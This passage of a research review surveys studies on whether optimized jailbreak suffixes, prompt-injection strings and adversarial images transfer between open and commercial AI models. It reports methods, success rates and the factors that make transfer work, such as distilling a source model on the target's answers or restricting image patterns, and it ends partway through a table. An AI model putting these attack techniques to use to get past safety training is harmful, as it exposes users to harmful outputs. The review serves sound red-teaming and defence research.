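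### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested transfer to 13 open chat models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, the 2025 journal version of their 2024 paper. They reused three source sets from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, two Vicuna models, and those two plus two Guanaco models. They optimized three suffixes for each set so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. They report the average increase in the rate of harmful answers compared with using no suffix, as judged by the classifier Llama-Guard.

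The test favored the attacker in three ways. Each search could run for up to 24 hours and took an average of about 1,730 steps, against 500 for Zou and colleagues. Meade and colleagues also tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had optimized them on, so a suffix had to work on a new model but not on new requests. When a suffix lowered the rate of harmful answers, they counted the change as zero, which can only raise the average.

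Transfer was still inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. Unlike the other easier targets, OpenChat-3.5 resisted the suffixes. The average rise was close to zero for every source set on six other models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The 2024 version by Meade and colleagues reports an average rise of exactly zero for one model in each family.

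These results give no evidence that suffixes optimized on four models transfer more widely than those optimized on one. Suffixes from the four-model ensemble had no more effect on the six resistant models than those from Vicuna-7B alone, and the paper mentions transfer to Koala-7B only for the Vicuna-only sets.

Differences between the source and target models do not fully explain the failures either. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted the attack even though it shares a base model with the Vicuna models in this study, which were fine-tuned from Llama 2.

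Meade and colleagues also checked whether their method explained why their results differed from those of the 2023 paper. They repeated the 2023 procedure on the four-model ensemble, optimizing for 500 steps on requests from the original collection. They scored responses by keyword matching and took the best of three suffixes on 388 new requests. Their rates for the two Vicuna models, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat were similar to the original ones, and Llama-2-7B-Chat again showed no transfer. They conclude that the two papers' results differ because they tested different models. The replication gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because MPT-7B-Chat was the only successful transfer to a model outside the Vicuna and Guanaco sources. In a separate test, also scored by keyword matching, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

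The journal version has a more neutral title and claims only that the suffixes do not transfer consistently, meaning that a suffix from one source set does not work on a majority of the other models. It explicitly leaves open the possibility that some suffixes transfer to the resistant models. A suffix that broke GPT-3.5 and four of the 13 open models would count as inconsistent but would still be a serious problem for GPT-3.5.

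### Other sources and search methods

Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes transfer better when they are optimized on models that are harder to attack than Vicuna and Guanaco. They used the six resistant models as sources, first individually and then in three pairs. Each pair came from a single family because GCG needs source models with the same tokenizer. None of the nine source sets gave consistent transfer. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, which differ mainly in size.

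Many of these suffixes, however, barely worked on their own sources. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Of the three suffixes optimized on both Llama 2 models, two drew no harmful answers from either model. Tests of such suffixes can't show whether a suffix that worked on its sources would have transferred.

The study used 21 source sets and 63 suffixes. For some targets, Meade and colleagues picked the source set that had transferred best, and still found almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or on Starling-7B-β, the newer of the two Starling models. But only five source sets contained more than one model. Four were pairs from one family, and the fifth was the Vicuna and Guanaco ensemble. The study is good evidence that suffixes optimized on ensembles of closely related models do not transfer to these targets.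 It did not test an ensemble of unrelated models, such as the mixtures of Llama, Vicuna and Qwen that Nurlanov and colleagues later built without gradients.

Transfer was similarly inconsistent with two other search methods. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time from tokens to which the source model assigns high probability, and AutoDAN evolves readable text by repeated mutation. Meade and colleagues ran both methods on Vicuna-7B alone and on the two Vicuna models together. Transfer to the six resistant models was again particularly poor.

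Some of these attacks were also weak on their source models. BEAST succeeded on 33.3% of the requests it was trained on with Vicuna-7B, compared with the 95% its developers had reported. AutoDAN prompts made on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 46.7% of requests to that model and 97.3% of requests to Guanaco-7B, but none to Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack can evidently succeed much more often on its target than on its source if the target is easy enough to attack.

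### Two kinds of safety training

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in training. Of the 13 models, only the six resistant ones had preference optimization for safety. The others had supervised fine-tuning at most.

A model trained with fine-tuning alone can look just as safe until someone attacks it. Meade and colleagues trained one such model, DistilLlama2-7B, from the Llama 2 base model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. According to the 2024 version, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks when no suffix was added, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-β. Running 100 steps of GCG directly on the fine-tuned models raised their rates of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, but had no effect on Starling-7B-β or Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to some fine-tuned models, including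 Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained on general instructions and 2,000 safety examples.

It is less clear that preference optimization itself protects a model. The resistant models also differ from the others in their data and developers, and several had been extensively tested by people trying to break them. In the study's one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters twice on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once by direct preference optimization, and the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimization to work properly, and they acknowledge that data and scale may also matter independently. Preference optimization may therefore be mostly a sign that a developer put more work into safety.

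The prompts may also have contributed to the gap. Meade and colleagues gave the Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat models a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told them not to produce harmful content. Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT got only general instructions to be helpful and polite. The safety message may therefore have helped OpenChat, the fine-tuned model that resisted. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted without a system message, and Saferpaca was vulnerable although its training had included the safety message.

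### Why GPT-3.5 was vulnerable

GPT-3.5 does not fit the pattern, since OpenAI had used preference optimization on it and suffixes still transferred. Its safety training may have been weaker than Llama 2's. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes transferred because Vicuna, a source model, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In either case, the 2023 results would be genuine but would be weak evidence about transfer to a robust target with no such connection to the sources.

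DistilLlama2-7B offers a partial test of the second explanation. It was trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's, and it also shares a base model with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues list it among their source models, yet they found almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat from any source. Training a source model on a target's outputs is therefore not enough to make suffixes transfer to that target, so GPT-3.5 was probably an easier target whether or not its link to Vicuna mattered. Such training may still help when the target is easier to break.

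### Twenty sources, one at a time

Wertheizer and colleagues tested many more combinations of source and target. For each of 20 open models, they optimized one suffix per request for about 100 requests, then tried the suffixes on the other models. They did not optimize any suffix against several models jointly, so the experiment shows how much the choice of source and target matters but not what an ensemble adds. The table gives success rates for some of the targets.

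| Target | Suffixes made on the target itself | Suffixes from other models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat-7B | 81% | 60–82% |
| Starling-7B-α | 75% | 34–78% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 19–38% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 54% | 0–12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23% | 0–1% |
| Gemma-7B | 17% | 0–4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 8–25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 0–1% |

Transfer success depended far more on the target model than on the source. Suffixes from each source succeeded on an average of 18% to 26% of requests across the other models, while average success on each target ranged from 0% for Phi-2 to 73% for NeuralChat. A study could therefore report a high or low transfer rate depending on the targets it chose, whatever its source models were.

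Much of the apparent transfer may have occurred because the target models would have answered the requests with any odd string attached, or with none. The suffixes made on Llama-3-8B worked on only 1% of requests to that model, and those made on Baichuan2-7B worked on none, yet both sets succeeded on 73% of requests to NeuralChat and about a quarter of requests to Mistral. This explanation seems more likely than that attacks which failed on one model succeeded on another. Meade and colleagues subtracted each target's success rate without a suffix, but the rates in the table are not adjusted this way.

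That difference may help explain the conflicting results for Starling-7B-α. Meade and colleagues found almost no rise in success from any of the 2023 source sets, while Wertheizer and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 39% of requests. Besides subtracting the unattacked rate, Meade and colleagues gave Starling the safety message and used one suffix for all 25 requests, whereas Wertheizer and colleagues optimized a new one for each request. Each of these three choices would lower Meade and colleagues' figure.

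A very close relationship between source and target helped. Starling is a further-trained version of OpenChat, and suffixes from OpenChat succeeded on 78% of requests to it, 20 percentage points more than those from any other outside source. A looser relationship helped much less. In the paper's breakdown of attacks on Mistral, suffixes from six models that share Mistral's lineage succeeded on an average of 36% of requests, compared with 34% for the 13 other outside models. Sharing a base model did not help transfer between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 8% of requests to Vicuna, the lowest rate for any source, and suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama 2.

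Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. Vicuna's average is about 14% in the full source-by-target comparison but about 5% in another summary in the same paper. Checking answers by hand also changed the lowest rates most. The rate across all 20 sources fell from 2.5% to 1.5% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 36.6% to 36.0% on Mistral.

The success rate also depended on the requests. Wertheizer and colleagues optimized another set of suffixes on five source models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. On Mistral, these suffixes succeeded 11.8% of the time, about a third of the rate in the main test.

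Developers can also make a target model harder to attack with transferred suffixes. Wertheizer and colleagues' defense, a short round of extra training that uses no adversarial suffixes, cut attack success on Mistral from about 36% to about 1% across the same 20 sources. A suffix optimized on an ensemble that resembles a developer's original model may therefore still fail on the version the developer releases.

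### Merged models

Tests on merged models, each a combination of fine-tuned versions of one base model, show more directly what a source ensemble adds. Zhe and colleagues built families of merged models from six base models that had all been through fine-tuning and preference optimization. Besides their own worst-case attack, they ran ordinary GCG on each family's base model and also ran an ensemble version of GCG, for which they list Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B as the sources.

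| Family of merged targets | GCG on the family's own base model | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 43.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 19.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 23.5% | 9.2% |

Adding Vicuna as a second source alongside Llama-2-7B-Chat doubled the success rate on targets descended from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same two sources did badly on most of the other families, where a single source closely related to the target did better in four cases out of five. The sharp drop on Llama-2-13B is especially striking because that model comes from the same developer and generation as one of the sources. This result is consistent with Meade and colleagues' finding that suffixes did not transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2.

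In the first column, suffixes made on the six bases worked on 11% to 24% of requests to their merged descendants, even though all six bases had undergone preference optimization. The protection that preference optimization gives against suffixes from other models evidently does not extend to suffixes made on a model's parent.

In a further test, Zhe and colleagues used merged models as sources and gave every attack the same total computation. Equalizing computation answers one of the main objections to comparing large ensembles with small ones.

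| Family of merged targets | GCG on one merged source | GCG on three merged sources | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0% | 41.6% | 7.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 29.8% | 7.8 points |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 53.1% | 4.7 points |

Three sources beat one on every family, even though each search had to divide its computation among them. This is some of the best evidence that a source ensemble helps against related targets, but some of the gain may come from using sources closer to the target rather than from using more of them. The main experiments had only five fine-tuned models. Each source combined three of them and each target combined two, so only one possible set of three avoids both of a given target's models. If the three sources really came from three different sets, as the paper describes, at least two of them included at least one of the target's models.

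Choosing a better source sometimes mattered more than adding sources. For Qwen-7B, success was 19.8% with the base model as the source and 48.4% with a single merged model. Adding two more merged models made a difference of only 4.7 points. Those two tests may also have used different amounts of computation.

Zhe and colleagues' own attack did not clearly improve when they added more fine-tuned models to the source. They mixed two, three or four fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and tested the suffixes on a merged model built for summarization and dialogue, tasks none of the sources had been trained on. Success was 72%, 73% and 69%, respectively. The choice of mixtures mattered more. Attacking the mixture that best resisted the current suffix, instead of random mixtures, raised success by 9 to 33 percentage points across the six families. This comparison is cleaner than the one with GCG because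 the rest of the attack stayed the same, and it suggests that attacking the hardest source can help a suffix transfer to related models outside the source set.

The benefit shrank as the targets became less similar to the sources. The same attack succeeded on 61% to 89% of requests on merged models, but on 27% to 51% on fine-tuned models that had not been merged. Success was much lower still when the targets came from a different base model.

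### Newer closed models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the study of AI agents that read hidden instructions, has the most informative results on more recent commercial targets. Its attack put optimized strings before and after the hidden instruction, because a suffix alone did much worse in early tests. All the strings were optimized on a single source model, Qwen3-4B. Some were optimized for one task, and universal strings were optimized for 18 combinations of task and instruction. A test counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action.

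| Target | Strings made for one task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The universal strings kept more than half of their success on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source, but very little on models from other developers, so size was not the main barrier. The within-family rates may overstate the attack's success, though. A plain instruction with no optimized strings worked in about a quarter of the tests on Qwen3-4B that involved a messaging tool, and the transfer rates do not subtract what such an instruction would achieve on each target. The study also used only strings that had worked at least once on the source, so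 a random string from the same search would probably have transferred less well.

The universal strings were weaker than the single-task strings on the source model but stronger on every other Qwen model and on Gemini. Optimizing over more tasks may therefore also have made the strings less dependent on the source model, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

GPT-5's result reflects its general resistance to attacks as well as its difference from Qwen. The study also ran TAP, an attack in which a second language model rewrites a readable instruction using feedback from the target. TAP succeeded in 45.2% of tests on Qwen3-4B but 4.7% on GPT-5, even though it could adapt to GPT-5's responses. A string made without access to GPT-5 was unlikely to do better.

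These results use only one source model, so they measure how well an attack on Qwen3-4B transfers, not whether using several source models improves transfer. None of these studies optimized a suffix against several source models and then tested it on a flagship model of late 2026. *NeuronFuzz* comes closest, but it tested readable templates instead of suffixes on Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

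## Experiments on vision-language models, where ensembles mostly failed

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures as well as text. Most open ones have three parts: an encoder that turns a picture into vectors, a small network called a connector that converts these into the kind of vectors the language model normally gets from words, and the language model itself. Anyone with the parameters can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a harmful answer, then adjust the pixels until the picture, like an adversarial suffix, makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

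Images are also easier to optimize than suffixes, because pixels can change in small steps. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) estimated that a successful image took less than 40% of the computation of a successful GCG string. Images also avoid the tokenizer problem, because every model's gradient is taken over the same pixels. An attacker can therefore combine gradients from unrelated models in one source ensemble.

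### One image against eight models

The most controlled test of source ensembles comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves, with different combinations of encoder, language model and training data. As in a joint suffix search, they minimized the summed loss over all source models and many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful and useful it was. They rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so their percentages are average scores, not attack success rates.

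They first optimized images against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image broke its source model within 500 steps but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. They then optimized one image against each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image broke all eight of its source models, on requests that the search had not used, but failed on every model outside the ensemble. Running the search for much longer didn't help.

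Neither weak attacks nor robust targets can explain these failures. The images worked well against every model they were optimized on, and the targets were easy to break with images optimized on them directly. Many targets also had little safety training to overcome, because some of the underlying language models never had any and building a vision-language model can undo what safety training there was.

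Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one and reached the same loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image can take too many forms. A 20-token suffix can take at most about 10¹⁰⁰, while their images could take about 10 to the power of two million. The search may therefore be able to fit a separate attack on each source model into one image, without needing a weakness that the models share. Text searches seem to have less room, since Tian and colleagues' jointly optimized strings lost some success on their own source models.

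The learning-theory bound is about 21,000 independent source models for a 20-token suffix and more than 400 million for one of these images. But the larger number of options can't fully explain why ensembles mostly failed here. Attackers of image classifiers also have vastly more options than a suffix attacker, and their targeted attacks still transferred fairly often with only four source models.

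### Closely related sources

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for transfer between versions of one model that differed in a single detail of training, where transfer should be easiest.

- Four versions started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and three of them had extra training data. An image made on the version without the extra data raised the other three's scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked version.
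- An image made on a model after one pass through its training data worked less and less well as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, against about 30% with no attack.
- Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model. An image made on a version without this extra stage did not transfer at all to a version with it.

The last result is the most surprising, because the two versions had the same parts and the same starting point. The extra stage changes the connector that joint training starts with, and Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the connector largely determines whether an image transfers.

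They then pooled these nine versions, optimized images against one, two or eight of them, and tested the images on a version they had not attacked. Transfer rose with each increase in the number of sources, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. Only the version with the extra training stage resisted an image optimized on all eight others.

This is the study's only evidence that a larger ensemble helps, and it doesn't separate the effect of the number of models from that of their similarity to the target. The set of eight always included the target's closest relatives. For the model after three passes, for example, it included the same model after two, which is a closer match than the model after one. In the exception, eight sources that closely resembled one another did not help against a target that differed from all of them in one important respect. The earlier calculation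 with correlated losses predicts this result when the sources resemble each other but not the target.

Ordinary fine-tuning can be enough to create such a difference. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that break a base model often fail once a developer has fully fine-tuned it. The paper's attack randomly changes the base model's encoder to imitate fine-tuned versions, and the resulting images reportedly transfer well to real fine-tuned models. An attacker who knows the target's base model can therefore create models similar to the target, but this doesn't help when the base model is unknown.

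### Inputs and internal representations

Rando and colleagues compared adversarial images and suffixes, both optimized on Chameleon-7B. Chameleon has no separate connector and instead converts images into tokens, which it processes together with the text. Because this conversion has no usable gradient, the team trained a small network to approximate the conversion. The table gives success rates on 80 requests held out from the search.

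| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Images (all six settings) | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG, one training request | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| GCG, 10 training requests | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GCG, 20 training requests | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Half of the settings behind the images' apparent complete failure were not a fair test, because images made with one version of the approximation stopped working even on Chameleon-7B when it processed them in the normal way. Images made with the other version, one per request, still worked on that model for 47.5% of requests, but they also did poorly on the other two models, scoring 0% and 10%. The suffixes did better on LLaVA-1.6, but erratically, and the effect disappeared when the number of training requests doubled from 10 to 20.

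Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a general explanation for this difference. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange those representations in similar ways. Take a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network can compute exactly the same function with transformed representations:

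$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

Any change to x affects both networks equally. If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of its size on the first network. Then δ pushes the second network's output in the wrong direction half the time, and its effect is typically √(2/πH) times as large as on the first. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, that is just over 1%.

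Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels transferred, but attacks on inner layers rarely did. The number of source models (one, three, five or seven) made no visible difference, perhaps because the classifiers were so similar that one source was nearly enough.

For language models, they optimized soft prompts, which are lists of internal vectors placed before the request in place of words. These almost never worked on independently developed models but often worked on fine-tuned versions of the source model. However, the attack's strength on the source model itself varied widely between runs.

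Although a picture is an input, Gupta and colleagues argue that it acts more like a change to the language model's internal state, because each model's connector translates it differently. Otherwise, by their proof, an attack on a picture should transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function. To test this, they skipped the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion about the connector. But soft prompts also enter the language model directly and mostly failed to transfer, so removing the connector is evidently not enough unless the language models are similar.

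Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that they did not test models like Chameleon. Their account is best read as a reason to expect poor transfer from images, not as proof that transfer must be poor.

### Counterexamples with one source

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used one source model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to make a single image that worked on several other models. They limited the kinds of pattern the search could use and rewarded answers close in meaning to the target answer, not only those that matched its exact words. The attack also adds wording to each request, so the table separates the effect of the image from the effect of the added wording, using success rates on one set of requests.

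| Model | No attack | Added wording only | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the wording accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The image clearly transferred to the other three targets, including GLM, which comes from a different developer. Without the limits on its pattern, the image still succeeded on 63.3% of requests to the source model, but on only 2.3% to Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% to GLM. This supports the idea that unrestricted images have too much freedom, and suggests that restricting the search can produce transfer where adding seven source models did not.

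The results on commercial models are much weaker. Average success on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% to 32%. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the rise on any one model could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues also don't report how well the added wording worked on these models without the image.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, propose another reason for the failures. They found that jailbreak images sit in very narrow regions of low loss. Changing the source model's parameters by as little as 0.0002 could make an image stop working, so it is no surprise that the image fails on a differently trained model. Their attack looks for broader low-loss regions, as the common-weakness method does for image classifiers.

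It helped only a little on commercial models. Even when a request counted as a success if any of 100 different images worked, the success rate was at most 3% on GPT-5, 5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one of the three sets of requests, the rates with a single image per request were 2%, 0% and 3%, respectively. The paper gives no rates without an attack, so some of these requests may have succeeded without the images.

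The same method did far better in a later comparison in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the only source, it succeeded against both InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B on about 82% of requests about economic harm. Those models answered only 4% and 7% of such requests in plain text. In the original paper, the method succeeded on only 3% to 28% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even with 100 images per request. The tests used different sources, targets, requests and judges, and nobody has established which of these explains the gap. The failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported therefore do not extend to every newer attack and model.

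*Jailbreak Connectivity* also reports the newest results on commercial models. Its attack beat FigStep, which writes the request into an image as text, by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the attack trains its classifiers on each target's responses, so this is not transfer in the sense used here.

### Changing what a model sees

Adversarial images made using ensembles of CLIP encoders did transfer to commercial models, but the goal was only to make a model describe the wrong object, not to make it give an answer it was trained to refuse.

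Refusal probably isn't the whole explanation for the difference, since jailbreak images also failed on models with little safety training. Any model that describes pictures well must respond to cat-like features by mentioning a cat, so an attacker who adds those features exploits something all these models have learned. But no task teaches different models to respond the same way to a meaningless pattern that triggers harmful answers.

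FigStep fits this explanation. It involves no optimization, yet in Cui and colleagues' tests it succeeded on an average of 66.5% of requests to five open models, compared with 40.6% with no attack, presumably because all five can read text in images. Cui and colleagues' own image developed shapes that resembled letters once they restricted the search.

Gupta and colleagues list other differences between the image attacks that transfer and those that don't. Some successful attacks only provoke generally toxic text, and others use a new image for each request, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would make models give useful answers to any harmful request. It is still unclear which of these differences matters most.

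### What carries over to suffixes

The near-total failure of the ensembles should not be expected with text, because suffixes have far fewer possible forms than images and language models all learn from text, much of it the same. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 16 models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They optimized GCG suffixes on two models at a time, without a picture, and tried them on the other 14. Every attack transferred to some of them. The same suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target. Suffixes tended to do better when the target's language model came from the same family as the sources'. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference, as expected with no picture to encode.

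These targets may have been unusually easy to attack, because vision training can weaken a language model's refusals. The experiment also did not test suffixes optimized on only one model, so it shows that text can transfer where images failed, but not that optimizing on a second model helped.

The theory's warning that success on the sources is an unreliable measure of transfer does carry over, and Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles support it. Their tests on nearly identical versions of a model also show that the models used to check transfer must not be closely related to the sources.

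## Measurements inside models: what predicts transfer

A success rate shows that a suffix transferred but does not explain why. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training had helped their suffixes work on GPT-3.5. They based this on earlier research into distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. That research found that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between student and teacher than between independently trained models. Zou and colleagues proposed testing their idea with students of other chatbots.

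Their own suffixes from Claude-trained models did not settle the question. Several teams have since looked for the cause of transfer in the models' activations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

### Models that group prompts alike

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured the similarity of the models' activations on harmless prompts only, so that refusals would not affect the result. Activations from two models may be lists of different lengths, so the team compared which prompts each model represents as close together.

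Take four prompts, and link each one to its nearest neighbor in each model.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about the sea | Poem about the sea |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |

The similarity score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{links present in both models}}{\text{links present in at least one model}}$$

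Three links are present in both models and five in at least one, so the score is 0.6. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and linked each to its 100 nearest neighbors. Two unrelated arrangements would then score about 0.005, while two models that share two thirds of their links would score 0.5. Few pairs scored higher than 0.5. The team took the activations from about four fifths of the way through each model because that depth best predicted transfer. Choosing the depth this way may make the relationship look a little stronger than it is.

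They then gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. A judge scored ten answers to each prompt for how harmful and useful they were. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its answers, and it succeeded if its best answer scored at least half the maximum. Collecting repeated answers was worthwhile because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the minimum to the maximum.

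For each pair of models, the team calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They measured this as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Highly similar pairs never had a low value, while values for dissimilar pairs varied and were sometimes as high as those for similar pairs. Wertheizer and colleagues found a comparable pattern with GCG suffixes, where similarity predicted transfer within model families but not across them.

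The 380 pairs in the analysis count every two models twice, once in each direction. Since the team averaged the two directions, only 190 results are distinct. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family, so family membership may account for much of that trend.

The statistic measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, which is close to the correlation q between source and target in the earlier calculation. A high value does not mean that many prompts transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the statistic would be 1, its maximum.

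Most of the prompts used techniques such as role-play, coded text, persuasion and style instructions rather than optimized suffixes, though at least two of the 33 techniques used ready-made GCG suffixes. None of the prompts were optimized on the source model, so the experiment lacks the overfitting that makes it hard for a new suffix to transfer. The results may still carry over to new suffixes if all jailbreaks work in much the same way inside a model, a possibility that *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) raises.

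Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on a shared input can transfer without any match between the models' internal representations. This seems to conflict with the findings, but their proof covers only networks that compute the same function. Real chat models compute different functions, and two models that group harmless prompts similarly probably also respond more similarly to a strange string of text.

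### Making a source more like the target

Angell and colleagues also tested whether raising similarity would raise transfer. They trained three student models on answers from a teacher model in another family, leaving out its answers to harmful requests. Similarity rose most in one pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared 59% of links instead of 44%. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

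After distillation, ready-made jailbreaks that were strong on the student did better on the teacher, as did GCG suffixes optimized on the student. At every strength threshold, suffixes from the distilled student transferred better than those from the same model before distillation, and the gain was larger for larger students. This is essentially the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, run on open models. Because the team changed the source model, the result is better evidence of causation than a correlation among existing models.

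It is less clear that similarity was the cause. Imitating a teacher can also change how a student phrases its answers and how readily it refuses. The experiment had no comparison group of students trained on a third model's answers, which would have shown whether any extra training helps. The timing doesn't fit well either, since similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a different course. This mismatch may have arisen because the team measured similarity at only one layer.

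The choice of prompts may have contributed too. The team calculated transfer only for prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold. If distillation made a student harder to break, fewer prompts would pass the threshold, and those that did would be stronger and might have worked better on the teacher anyway. The title of the paper's 2026 version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training a source on the target's answers can improve transfer.

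Such training may help less within a family. In control tests by Angell and colleagues, distillation between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity. This may partly explain why Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer from DistilLlama2-7B to its teacher, which has the same base model.

### The push away from refusal

Ball and colleagues measured how optimized suffixes affect a model's activations. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B.

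Their measurements depend on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activations for a request alone, and a′ the activations for the request with a suffix. Then

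$$\text{push} = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert (a' - a)_{\perp v} \rVert$$

The push is how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves them perpendicular to the refusal direction v. In two dimensions with v = (1, 0), a suffix that moves the activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

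The team then tested how well these quantities predicted whether a suffix made for one request would work on another. They included a third quantity, how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. Each number in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Quantity | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
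|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
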